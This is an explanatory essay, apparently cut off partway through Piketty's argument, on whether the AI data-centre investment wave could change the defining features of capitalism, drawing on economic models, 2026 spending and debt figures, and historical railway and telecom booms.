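# Whether a large AI investment wave could change capitalist market systems

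## What a capitalist market system is and what would count as changing it

A capitalist market system is an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people live by selling their labour, and competing firms trade at market prices. Most rich countries have some version of it. In recent years, companies have spent heavily on data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence (AI). This is an investment wave, meaning a surge of spending on new productive assets. Some economists think that if machines come to do most of the work that people are now paid to do, the wave could alter who owns productive assets, what the owners earn and how much power workers have. Whether that would change the system, or only spread income differently within it, depends on which features define the system.

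### Three features that can change separately

Scholars do not agree on a definition of capitalism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) gives one that many would accept: private owners hold the productive assets, employers hire labour for money wages, markets allocate resources, and private investors direct production towards profit. Each of these features is very old, so none of them alone distinguishes capitalism from earlier systems.

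The most important disagreement here is over whether capitalism requires wage labour. Karl Marx thought capitalism could not exist without a large class of people who own no productive assets and must therefore sell their labour, while Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman thought a free market and private property were enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* is closer to Hayek and Friedman. It treats private control of most productive assets, people's legal ownership of their own labour power, and market allocation as defining features of capitalism, but the division between capitalists and workers as only typical. It gives exceptions to that division, such as a society of independent producers who sell what they make. It also notes that many socialists consider wage labour necessary for capitalism.

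Disagreement over how to define capitalism could take up the whole discussion. If AI ended paid work, a follower of Friedman might say that capitalism had continued and a follower of Marx that it had ended, even if they agreed on every fact. It is more useful to track private ownership, wage labour and market coordination separately.

Private ownership of an asset combines a claim on its income with the right to decide how it is used. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, stress the right to decide, because no contract can foresee every contingency and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The economist Ronald Coase (1991) argued in *The Institutional Structure of Production* that people on a market trade rights to perform certain actions, and that the legal system establishes those rights. A legislature can therefore change what ownership amounts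 to by changing the rights that come with it.

Wage labour, as a feature of the system, means that most people get most of their income from paid work. It differs from the legal right to one's own labour, which people would keep even if nobody wanted to hire them.

Coordination by competing firms and prices is less pure than it sounds. As a student around 1931, Coase was puzzled that Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run Russia as one big factory impossible, when the West had very large factories of its own. His answer was that using prices costs something: buyers and sellers have to discover the prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the goods and settle disputes. Where giving instructions is cheaper, a firm replaces the market. Coase called the firm a "little planned society" and observed that most resources in a modern economy are at work inside firms, under administrative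 direction. What makes the whole a market system is that a firm survives only if it coordinates more cheaply than the market or another firm would. (Hayek's argument that no central planner could gather the necessary knowledge is a separate claim, about whether planning on a larger scale can work.)

All three features are matters of degree. In *The System Paradigm Revisited*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai (2016) wrote that private ownership is "dominant" in a capitalist system, then asked whether 70 per cent would count as dominant and 69 per cent would not. He declined to set a number and relied on his readers' judgement. That is reasonable for telling France from the Soviet Union, but it works less well for an economy that moves slowly from one state to another. In that case, it may be easier to establish which way the economy is moving than when it has changed.

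### Capital, its share and its return

Capital means productive assets that people can make and own, such as machines, buildings, software and computers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay on wealth in a fully automated economy, defines it more broadly as everything productive besides labour, which includes land. The difference matters for an investment wave because investors can add chips but not land.

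The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, include the split between the two among the indicators they would track as AI advances. In developed countries, according to Trammell, the capital share has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent. The return to capital is something else: what a unit of capital earns in a year as a percentage of its value. One identity connects them:

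capital share = return to capital × (value of capital ÷ total income)

Capital's share of income also depends on the amount of capital, so the share can rise even when the return falls. In a hypothetical economy with capital worth 400, a yearly income of 100 and a return on capital of 8 per cent, owners receive 32 and workers 68. If capital doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, each added machine is a little less useful than the one before, so the return falls. Whether owners or workers gain share depends on how far it falls.

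| | Before | Capital doubles, return slips to 7% | Capital doubles, return drops to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of capital | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Total income | 100 | 130 | 122 |
| Income of owners | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Income of workers | 68 | 74 | 98 |
| Capital share | 32% | 43% | 20% |

The totals are based on the assumptions that the return falls in a straight line as capital grows and that each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output. They don't account for wear and tear. If the return ended near 5 per cent, the capital share would hardly change.

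In the middle case, investors earn less on each unit of capital, owners as a group receive a larger share of total income, and workers are still paid more than before. Disappointing returns on data centres therefore would not show that labour's share was rising, nor would a fall in that share show that wages were falling. People who argue about AI and capitalism often make such inferences.

### Transformative AI and compute

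Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The standard starting point is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which describes it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also offered more concrete tests, one of which is whether AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.

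A percentage of "human tasks" means little without a reference year, because people move on to new tasks as machines take over old ones. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal remark that automation has probably already absorbed over 80 per cent of what people did in 1800.

Karnofsky's definition is in one respect broader than an economist needs, because it would include AI that transformed the world through scientific research, surveillance or weapons while leaving most jobs alone. Economists have since proposed more economic criteria. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, requires total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig instead require AI to be able to perform all the cognitive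 work humans can. The organisers of a 2025 conference of economists asked participants to assume that such a technology existed and to reason from there. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, uses a description by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of millions of systems at or beyond the level of the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

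AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. AI that did all cognitive work need not end wage labour, because carers, builders and cooks would still have jobs until robots could do their work. AI could also meet a productivity test while most people were still employed. None of the definitions includes ownership, so transformative AI could in principle arrive with every feature of the market system still in place.

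Compute is the capacity to run computations, which AI systems use up as they work. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A chip is capital that lasts for years and supplies compute hour by hour. Unused compute cannot be stored. Firms can buy chips or rent compute, so a company that replaces its staff with AI may own none of the capital that now does the work.

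### Different outcomes or different rules

Greater inequality is not in itself a change of system. Kornai separates the primary characteristics of capitalism from the secondary ones that follow from them. The primary characteristics are private ownership, market coordination, and a ruling political group that upholds both. High income inequality and fast technical progress are secondary. Incomes could therefore become extremely unequal while all the primary characteristics remained.

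The same reasoning applies to changes that favour workers. The welfare states built after the Second World War insured people against illness and unemployment, paid for schools and health care out of taxes, and gave unions a say over working conditions. But productive property stayed private and markets still allocated most inputs and outputs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on socialism. A welfare state limits what owners can do and redistributes a great deal of income, but the economy remains recognisably capitalist. The basic rules concern who may own productive assets and who decides how to use them. A law that barred individuals from accumulating company shares would change those rules.

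Kornai's list, however, omits wage labour, because he built it to tell capitalism from Soviet-type socialism and both systems paid wages. Wage labour is also not a legal rule, as property law is. Most people live on wages because they own little else and employers want their work, so wage labour could disappear without any change in the law. Competition could too, if one firm outlasted all its rivals. These would be outcomes, like inequality, but they would also remove part of the system.

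### Three thought experiments

Three imaginary economies, none of them a prediction, show the features coming apart.

In thought experiment (a), machines do all the work and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, as in the fully automated world that Trammell describes. No one earns wages, but capital is still privately owned, and competing firms and prices still coordinate the economy. This economy fits Hayek and Friedman's definition but not Marx's. The thought experiment doesn't specify how many owners there are. Ten families might own everything, or every household might own the same amount, which would resemble what the philosopher John Rawls called a property-owning democracy. The three features are the same in both versions, although most people would be destitute or dependent on transfers in the first and comfortable in the second.

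In thought experiment (b), one private firm produces everything. Private ownership survives because shareholders own the assets. Wage labour can survive too, since the firm may hire people, though anyone who resigns has no other employer to go to. Coordination by competing firms does not survive. The firm may still charge prices for what it sells, but managers allocate steel and compute inside it, and no rival can undercut it when they decide badly. This is Lenin's one big factory with shareholders, and it fits neither column of Kornai's typology, which pairs planning with state ownership. It also shows why the right to decide needs separate attention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a café chain whose head office owns the shops with one whose local managers own them. Both chains are privately owned, but different people make the final decisions. Economy (b) is like the first chain, with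 the head office controlling all production.

In thought experiment (c), firms compete, but all shares belong equally to the public. In a detailed version by the economist John Roemer, every adult receives the same number of coupons, which can only be used to buy company shares. Shareholders collect dividends in ordinary money but may not sell their coupons for cash or give them away, and when they die their holdings return to the state for the next generation. This system abolishes private ownership in the usual sense but keeps competition, prices and differences in income between jobs. It also keeps wage labour, as long as most people earn more from work than from dividends.

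The ban on selling distinguishes (c) from ordinary private ownership. If a government handed out ordinary shares in equal portions and let people trade them, private ownership would remain, and sales and inheritance could undo the equal start within a generation or two. Roemer's scheme is also ambiguous, because individuals choose their shares and receive the dividends, so the assets are not collective property in the traditional socialist sense. But people cannot build up a fortune and pass it on. Existing public wealth funds, which invest on behalf of citizens, apply a related idea to part of an economy's assets.

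### What it means to entrench or erode a feature

Entrenching a feature means making it harder to change later, while eroding it means weakening it. A reform can entrench a feature by accident. Some socialists worry that Roemer's coupons would do this by getting people used to competitive habits and institutions that block deeper changes.

Private ownership becomes entrenched when owners gain new ways to resist taxes, regulation or transfers of property. It erodes when the public acquires the assets, or when the law takes away the owners' power to make decisions about them. A rise in capital's share of income is not enough to show that either has happened.

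Wage labour becomes entrenched when people have fewer ways to live without a job, and it erodes when fewer people depend mainly on wages. That erosion can be welcome, as when a family lives on dividends, or disastrous, as when no employer will hire anyone in the family.

The role of competition and prices in directing production becomes entrenched when new firms can enter markets more easily and customers can switch between firms, because it is then harder for anyone to gain control of production. That role erodes when a dominant firm, a cartel or a ministry directs more of production by instruction. The existence of a large firm does not prove erosion if rivals can still take its business.

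The features need not weaken or strengthen together. A shift towards economy (a) would by definition erode wage labour. It might entrench private ownership if owners no longer needed anyone's work, or erode it if voters without wages decided to share out ownership of the companies.

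## The size of the investment wave and whether its effects would outlast a crash

An investment wave can change ownership, wage labour or competition only if it is large compared with the rest of the economy and some of its effects survive a fall in spending. The current wave is already larger, relative to the American economy, than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. It is less clear how much of it would survive a crash, because much of the money buys chips that last only a few years.

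### How much companies are spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment that last for years) of the five American companies that build most AI data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 came to $755 billion, which is about 14 per cent of US private fixed investment and about 2.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Telecoms investment peaked at roughly 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s.

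These ratios are approximate because the companies spend worldwide, while the GDP figure is American, and because the totals include Amazon's warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI. If the five companies would have kept spending $155 billion a year without the AI wave, the wave accounts for about $600 billion in 2026, or 1.9 per cent of GDP. But the totals leave out xAI and specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

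The forecasts have risen since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, based on the companies' latest guidance at the end of October. Wachter and Wachter's figure for the same four was $690 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The market-research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

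| Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta (October 2026) | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| The same four and Oracle (June 2026) | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu (October 2026) | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

The 2027 column is much less certain. Wachter and Wachter pieced together their forecast from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets because none of the five companies had yet published one for that year. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar figure is a guess based on the companies' remarks that spending will rise again. The dollar totals also overstate the growth in computing capacity, since TrendForce attributes part of the increase to more expensive equipment.

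### Profits, debt and new shares

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for investment mostly with profits they had kept, rather than by borrowing or selling new shares. From 2020 to 2024 the five biggest spenders on data centres sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between them, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. In 2025 they sold $121 billion.

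Profits still pay for most of the investment, but little is now left over. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's calculation. In the last three months of that period, only Microsoft's was positive. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the $127 billion its operations brought in, according to figures from the research company GlobalData cited in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026).

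Borrowing has filled much of the gap. Cloud companies and data-centre developers around the world sold nearly $368 billion of bonds from January to late October 2026, more than six times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, so they now compete with governments and other companies for lenders' money. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, thinks credit may determine how fast the build-out goes (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, 2026).

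The debt does not yet look extreme beside the companies' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Since the end of 2024 the large cloud companies have added $365 billion of debt, while these yearly earnings have grown by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026). But depreciation, the fall in the value of equipment as it ages, is one of the largest costs for a company full of chips, so leaving it out makes the debt look easier to bear than it is.

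In 2026 the companies also began selling shares on an unprecedented scale. In June Alphabet raised $85 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, in what was then the largest share sale ever (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). In October Meta announced a $95 billion offering, of which about $60 billion will be new non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Buyers of those shares will own part of Meta but have no say in how it uses its data centres.

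Investors have not welcomed every plan. Oracle's share price fell after the company filed to raise $20 billion by selling shares and bonds, as Hess (2026) reported in November in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds*.

These totals leave out some of the spending. Fitzgerald notes that Meta has agreed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will rent them once they are running. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and signed for another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Such contracts would keep companies spending for a while after investors lost confidence and would spread the losses to landlords, suppliers and lenders.

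### What the spending implies about expected productivity

Companies that spend this much presumably expect a great deal from AI, and Wachter and Wachter try to estimate how much. They assume that a company buys equipment until the return on the last dollar spent just covers its cost. In their model, the amount it buys grows in proportion to productivity in the AI sector, so a company that wants twice as much equipment must believe that its productivity has doubled.

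The calculation needs only the spending figures and a rate of depreciation. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. Spending of $155 billion a year would then have maintained a stock worth 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion before the boom. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will have spent $2,452 billion on their estimates. Some of this replaces old equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock:

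productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The stock therefore grows to about $1,670 billion. To invest that much, the companies must believe that AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive, because with a smaller gain they would expect to lose money on the last equipment they bought.

The multiple depends more on the assumed life of the equipment than on the higher October forecasts for 2026, which barely change it. Alphabet tells investors that its servers last about six years, which gives a multiple of about 2.3 in the same formula.

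A jump of this size has a modest effect on the whole economy at first, because the AI sector made up only about 3 per cent of output before the boom. To look further ahead, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
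|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | one | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

AI's additions come on top of about 19 per cent of ordinary growth over seven years. The paper's introduction puts the addition in the singularity scenario at about 40 percentage points, but its abstract, table of results and model equations all give 58. The scenario labels can also mislead, because AI adds 2.8 percentage points a year to growth in the "transformative" one, which doesn't require AI to do most of the work in the economy.

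The probability-weighted average of the three outcomes is about 26 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the singularity scenario. The average therefore depends heavily on the 50 per cent chances. Wachter and Wachter chose that figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, not because of evidence about AI. The multiple of 2.7 is based on actual spending plans, while the scenarios mostly show what would follow if the same thing happened again.

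Even the 2.7 measures what managers believe, and they could all be wrong. Wachter and Wachter discuss this possibility, as well as a race in which every company builds as if it will win most of the market, so the industry builds too much. To see how much a race could explain, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and got multiples from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So a race does not explain the spending unless the companies have also misjudged the technology.

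The model cannot be used to work out who would gain, because it fixes capital's share of income at a third in both the AI sector and the rest of the economy and lets wages adjust without friction. Workers could do well or badly in any of the three scenarios.

### An earlier and much lower estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, as Wachter and Wachter report. He based the estimate on which tasks AI could take over and how much cost it would save on each. Such an estimate depends heavily on what AI can do at the time, and AI systems can now do far more than they could then.

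Comparing Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent directly with the moderate scenario's 5.4 per cent overstates the gap, because about a third of the 5.4 comes from the extra equipment itself, which a productivity figure leaves out. Without that third, the moderate scenario implies a productivity gain of roughly 3.6 per cent, about five times Acemoglu's.

The methods also fail in different ways. Adding up tasks leaves out tasks AI learns to do later and work nobody has thought of yet. An estimate inferred from investment includes managers' guesses about both, along with their mistakes. Acemoglu's figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much expectations had to change in two years for the present spending to make sense.

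### How a mistaken boom could have lasting effects

If the managers turn out to be wrong, the economy might still not return to where it was. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models conditions under which investors pay too much for AI companies, discover their mistake, and still leave the economy permanently with more capital and higher wages.

The model has two groups, workers and owners. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. Owners hold all the capital, and because they value wealth for its own sake, they become more willing to save as they get richer. A rich owner will therefore accept a lower return on capital than a poorer one would.

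Firms can invest in conventional capital, which is equipment that people work with, or in AI capital, which does tasks that workers would otherwise do. When capital is scarce, firms buy only the conventional kind. Once the capital stock passes a certain point, they add both, and the owners collect the income from the tasks that AI performs. As more income goes to the owners, they save more and accept a lower return, which makes it easier for the economy to sustain a large stock of capital.

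Caballero looks for steady states, which are levels of capital at which owners replace exactly what wears out. At a steady state, a unit of capital earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return that owners require. In most models, earnings per unit fall steadily as capital accumulates and the cost of holding it stays constant, so there is only one steady state. In Caballero's model, AI stops earnings per unit from falling for a while, because it adds to the supply of labour that conventional capital works with. The cost of holding capital also falls as owners get richer. If AI can take on enough work before it runs into limits such as power supply, the economy can have a low steady state and a high one, with a threshold between them.

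In the example Caballero uses for his diagrams, the low state has 1.15 units of capital, the threshold is at 1.28 and the high state has 1.53. By his formulas, a move from the low state to the high one would raise wages by about 3.5 per cent, reduce workers' share of income from 67 to 62 per cent and lower the interest rate from about 3.0 to 2.6 per cent. He did not fit these numbers to data, so they illustrate how the model behaves but do not estimate the size of the effect in a real economy.

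### Why only over-optimism starts the move

Between the low state and the threshold, a unit of capital earns less than it costs to hold, so owners who forecast this correctly will not buy more. The high state could sustain itself once the economy reached it, but Caballero shows that under his assumptions, no path of correctly forecast prices leads there from the low state, even if every owner would like to make the move.

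Owners can push the stock of AI capital past the threshold by mistake. Suppose they come to believe that this capital will earn an extra return that it will never pay. They bid up its price, which makes new equipment worth building, and they cut their consumption to pay for it. If the stock passes the threshold before they learn the truth, prices fall but the capital stays, because the owners are by then rich enough to hold it at the return it really earns.

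If they learn too soon, prices fall further, and owners stop replacing all the equipment that wears out. The stock of equipment shrinks until the economy is back in the low state. This happens even though the technology works just as well as it does when they learn later.

In Caballero's example, a boom succeeds only if optimism lasts for years. Owners in both his successful boom and his failed one begin by expecting an extra return of 5 percentage points a year. That belief takes 20 years to fade by half in the successful case and one year in the failed case. His limit on how fast capital can grow implies that the economy needs at least four years to reach the threshold, even if owners invest all their income. Real investors see company accounts every three months. To stay optimistic long enough, they would have to learn unusually slowly, or the true returns would have to be good enough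 to keep their hopes up.

The model also probably understates the damage if the boom fails. In the model, everyone always has a job, and wages never fall below their starting level. Owners fund the boom with their own money, so a correction reduces their wealth but bankrupts nobody. In 2026, however, companies are borrowing heavily, and lenders demanding repayment could force a company to stop building or sell its data centres at the worst moment.

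Neither outcome changes the basic rules of a market system. In the high state, private owners still hold the capital and workers still live on wages, although owners take more of the income. The boom's lasting effects would change the system itself only if owners used that income to gain political power or if workers lost bargaining power, and Caballero's model includes neither possibility.

### A worked example

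A simple calculation with Caballero's formulas shows what AI capital does to wages and to workers' share of income. Give capital an exponent of 1/3, and let a unit of AI capital do as much work as half the workforce, which is an AI productivity of 0.5. Then:

effective labour = 1 + 0.5 × AI capital

output = A × (conventional capital)^(1/3) × (effective labour)^(2/3)

wage = 2/3 × output ÷ effective labour

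The 1 in the first line is the human workforce, and A is a constant that sets the scale. Firms divide their capital between the two uses so that the last unit earns the same in each. With these numbers, firms start to buy AI capital once total capital reaches 1. The table sets output at 100 at that point and leaves out any limits on AI use from shortages of power or data.

| Total capital | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
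|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional capital | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 |
| AI capital | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Output | 79 | 100 | 167 |
| Wages | 53 | 67 | 67 |
| Income of owners | 26 | 33 | 100 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 67% | 40% |

As capital rises from 0.5 to 3, wages rise by 26 per cent and workers' share falls from 67 to 40 per cent. The capital levels are illustrative, not Caballero's steady states.

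Workers get all of the 26 per cent gain before firms buy any AI capital. It comes from ordinary investment that gives each worker more equipment. When capital rises from 1 to 3, output grows by two-thirds and the owners receive the whole increase. Each unit of capital earns the same at both levels, so the owners' income triples with the amount of capital.

Wages hold steady in that range because firms add conventional equipment at the same pace as AI adds to effective labour. If AI later hit a limit, such as a power shortage, all further investment would go into conventional equipment and wages would rise again. Wages do not fall in this model because of how Caballero sets up production, an assumption he does not test against data.

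### What earlier booms left behind

Railways are the most encouraging precedent. American companies had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 and 164,000 in 1890, according to figures that Wachter and Wachter collected. The network kept growing until 1916, when it reached 254,000 miles, despite financial panics in 1873 and 1893. After the second panic, court-appointed receivers controlled companies with about a quarter of the country's track. Shareholders and bondholders lost a lot of money, but the trains kept running on the same rails under new owners.

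About 63 per cent of the peak railway mileage has since disappeared, mostly because of cars and motorways. Wachter and Wachter conclude that a boom can build too much and still be based on a real gain in productivity. They point out that American income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. This growth is weak evidence about railways in particular, because electricity, steel and much else arrived in the same period.

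The railways also changed how capitalism worked. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), described them as the first modern business enterprises. A railway cost more than a family or a few partners could raise, so its founders sold shares and bonds to thousands of strangers. Trains running over hundreds of miles also needed constant coordination, so the companies hired salaried managers, arranged them in departments and had them keep detailed cost accounts. Ownership and day-to-day control gradually separated. Demand for railway finance helped to make New York the centre of the American capital market, and the banks and trading methods that developed there later served industrial companies too.

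Farmers and merchants complained that railways with no local competitor overcharged them, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency to regulate an industry. From 1906 the commission could set maximum rates, so private investors still owned the railways but no longer had full control over what they charged. In terms of the three features, the railway boom strengthened private ownership by giving more people a stake in it, moved some coordination from markets into large firms, and led the state to limit what owners could do.

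In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that major technologies follow a pattern. In the installation period, financiers invest heavily in new infrastructure until a crash. Governments and companies then rework their rules and institutions, and the technology spreads through the whole economy in the deployment period. If AI fits this pattern, market institutions could change more after a crash than during the boom. But Perez based the pattern on only five technological revolutions, and she chose them knowing how they had turned out.

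In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time, and several of the largest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. The cable stayed in the ground, and new owners bought it for a small fraction of what it had cost. Internet traffic grew as investors had expected, though later, and the new owners put more and more of the cable to use.

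The boom changed the rules much less than the railways had. After accounting frauds at WorldCom and the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which required executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. Ownership, wage labour and competition went on much as before. On this evidence, a boom can leave useful infrastructure behind without changing the economic system.

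### Chips wear out faster than track or fibre

One objection to both precedents is that chips do not last for decades, as track and fibre do. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so old ones lose value while they still run. At Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate of 25 per cent a year, the equipment would retain about 6 per cent of its value after ten years without replacement. At the 5 per cent rate Caballero uses in his example, it would retain about 60 per cent.

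How fast capital wears out matters a good deal for Caballero's argument. The high steady state exists because rich owners accept a lower return, but they still have to replace worn-out equipment. The faster capital wears out, the smaller the part of its cost that saving can reduce. If depreciation in his example rises from 5 to 6 per cent a year and everything else stays the same, his formulas leave only the low steady state. The high one would return only if AI could take on about six times as much work. If all capital depreciated at 25 per cent a year, AI equipment in the example wouldn't even earn enough to cover its own depreciation.

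A 25 per cent depreciation rate is too high for all capital, since most capital in the example is conventional and would last much longer. Caballero could also restore the high state by assuming a more productive technology. His general point, that a mistaken boom can have lasting effects, doesn't depend on one set of numbers. But the example fails so easily that it gives little reason to expect lasting effects from an investment wave made up largely of chips.

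A related worry is that much of today's hardware will end up as waste. Wachter and Wachter reply that they have already counted fast depreciation as a cost, and that the relevant question is whether the gain in productivity justifies the investment when companies make it. This is a fair answer about whether the money is well spent, but it doesn't show that the effects would continue once the spending stopped.

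Spending could also fall sharply without a crash. In a moderate scenario, the technology delivers what companies now expect, but no further jump follows. Companies then need to replace only what wears out, at a cost of about $441 billion a year. That is less than half of the $1.09 trillion estimated for 2027, so chip and server makers could face a slump even if their customers had judged AI correctly.

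Some parts of a data centre age more slowly. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet told investors in October that about 65 per cent of its technical spending went on servers and network equipment, and the other 35 per cent on data centres with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. Power connections and buildings would survive a bankruptcy much as railway embankments did. Trained AI models would survive too, since they are files that anyone who holds them can copy, though they would still need working chips to run on.

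Someone who bought unused fibre in 2002 could wait years for demand to catch up. But the buyer of a bankrupt data centre would soon need new chips, and would buy them only if AI work then earned enough to pay for them.

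## Whether accumulating capital raises or lowers capital's share of income

If the investment wave continues, owners will have more capital, but each unit of it will probably earn less. Their share of total income will rise only if the return falls by a smaller proportion than the ratio of capital to income rises. Most evidence suggests that in the past the return fell too fast for owners' share to rise. This might change if machines can do people's work without human help.

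### Why more capital can mean a smaller share

In his essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell uses hammers to explain diminishing returns. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. Owners can charge a high rent while hammers are scarce, but once there are more hammers than hands, they compete for people to use them, so the rent falls and wages rise.

An individual owner can still gain by accumulating more. Trammell and Patel imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs another sells more water at nearly the old price. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less together than before, and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water.

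The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour, and so determines how much the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 5 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and if they use 20 per cent more, it is about 2. Accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 (gross complements) and raises it if the elasticity is above 1 (gross substitutes). If the elasticity is 1, the share stays the same because the fall in the return offsets the growth in the amount of capital.

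### A formula for capital's share

Economists often use a production function that has the same elasticity at every level of capital. With output Y, capital K, labour L, elasticity σ and a weight a between 0 and 1, it is:

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, the return and the share follow:

return to capital = a × (Y/K)^(1/σ)

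capital share = a × (K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Dividing capital's share by labour's gives a version that is easier to use:

capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 35 per cent of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 35/65, or 0.54. Capital per worker then rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio grows by a factor of the square root of 10, to 1.70, and capital's share rises to 63 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth and capital's share falls to 5 per cent. The formula for Y is undefined at an elasticity of 1, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), in which the shares never change.

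| | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 146 | 224 | 309 |
| Income of owners | 35 | 7 | 78 | 194 |
| Income of workers | 65 | 139 | 146 | 114 |
| Return to capital (start = 100) | 100 | 2 | 22 | 56 |
| Capital share | 35% | 5% | 35% | 63% |

Workers earn more in all three cases. Even at an elasticity of 2, where their share drops from 65 to 37 per cent, their pay rises by about three-quarters. The example keeps technology fixed, and under that condition more capital never lowers wages in this formula. An economy with an elasticity of 0.5 would never reach ten times the capital, because owners would stop investing long before the return fell to a fiftieth of its original level.

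### Piketty's argument

In *The Capital-Labor Split in the Twenty-First Century*, a chapter of his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that accumulation tends to raise capital's share. His argument has four premises:

1. Capital's share equals the return to capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to income.
2. In the long run, that ratio approaches the savings rate divided by the economy's growth rate.
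3. Growth is likely to slow in this century, mainly because populations will grow more slowly, so the ratio will rise.
4. The elasticity of substitution is above 1, so the return will fall by proportionately less than the ratio rises.

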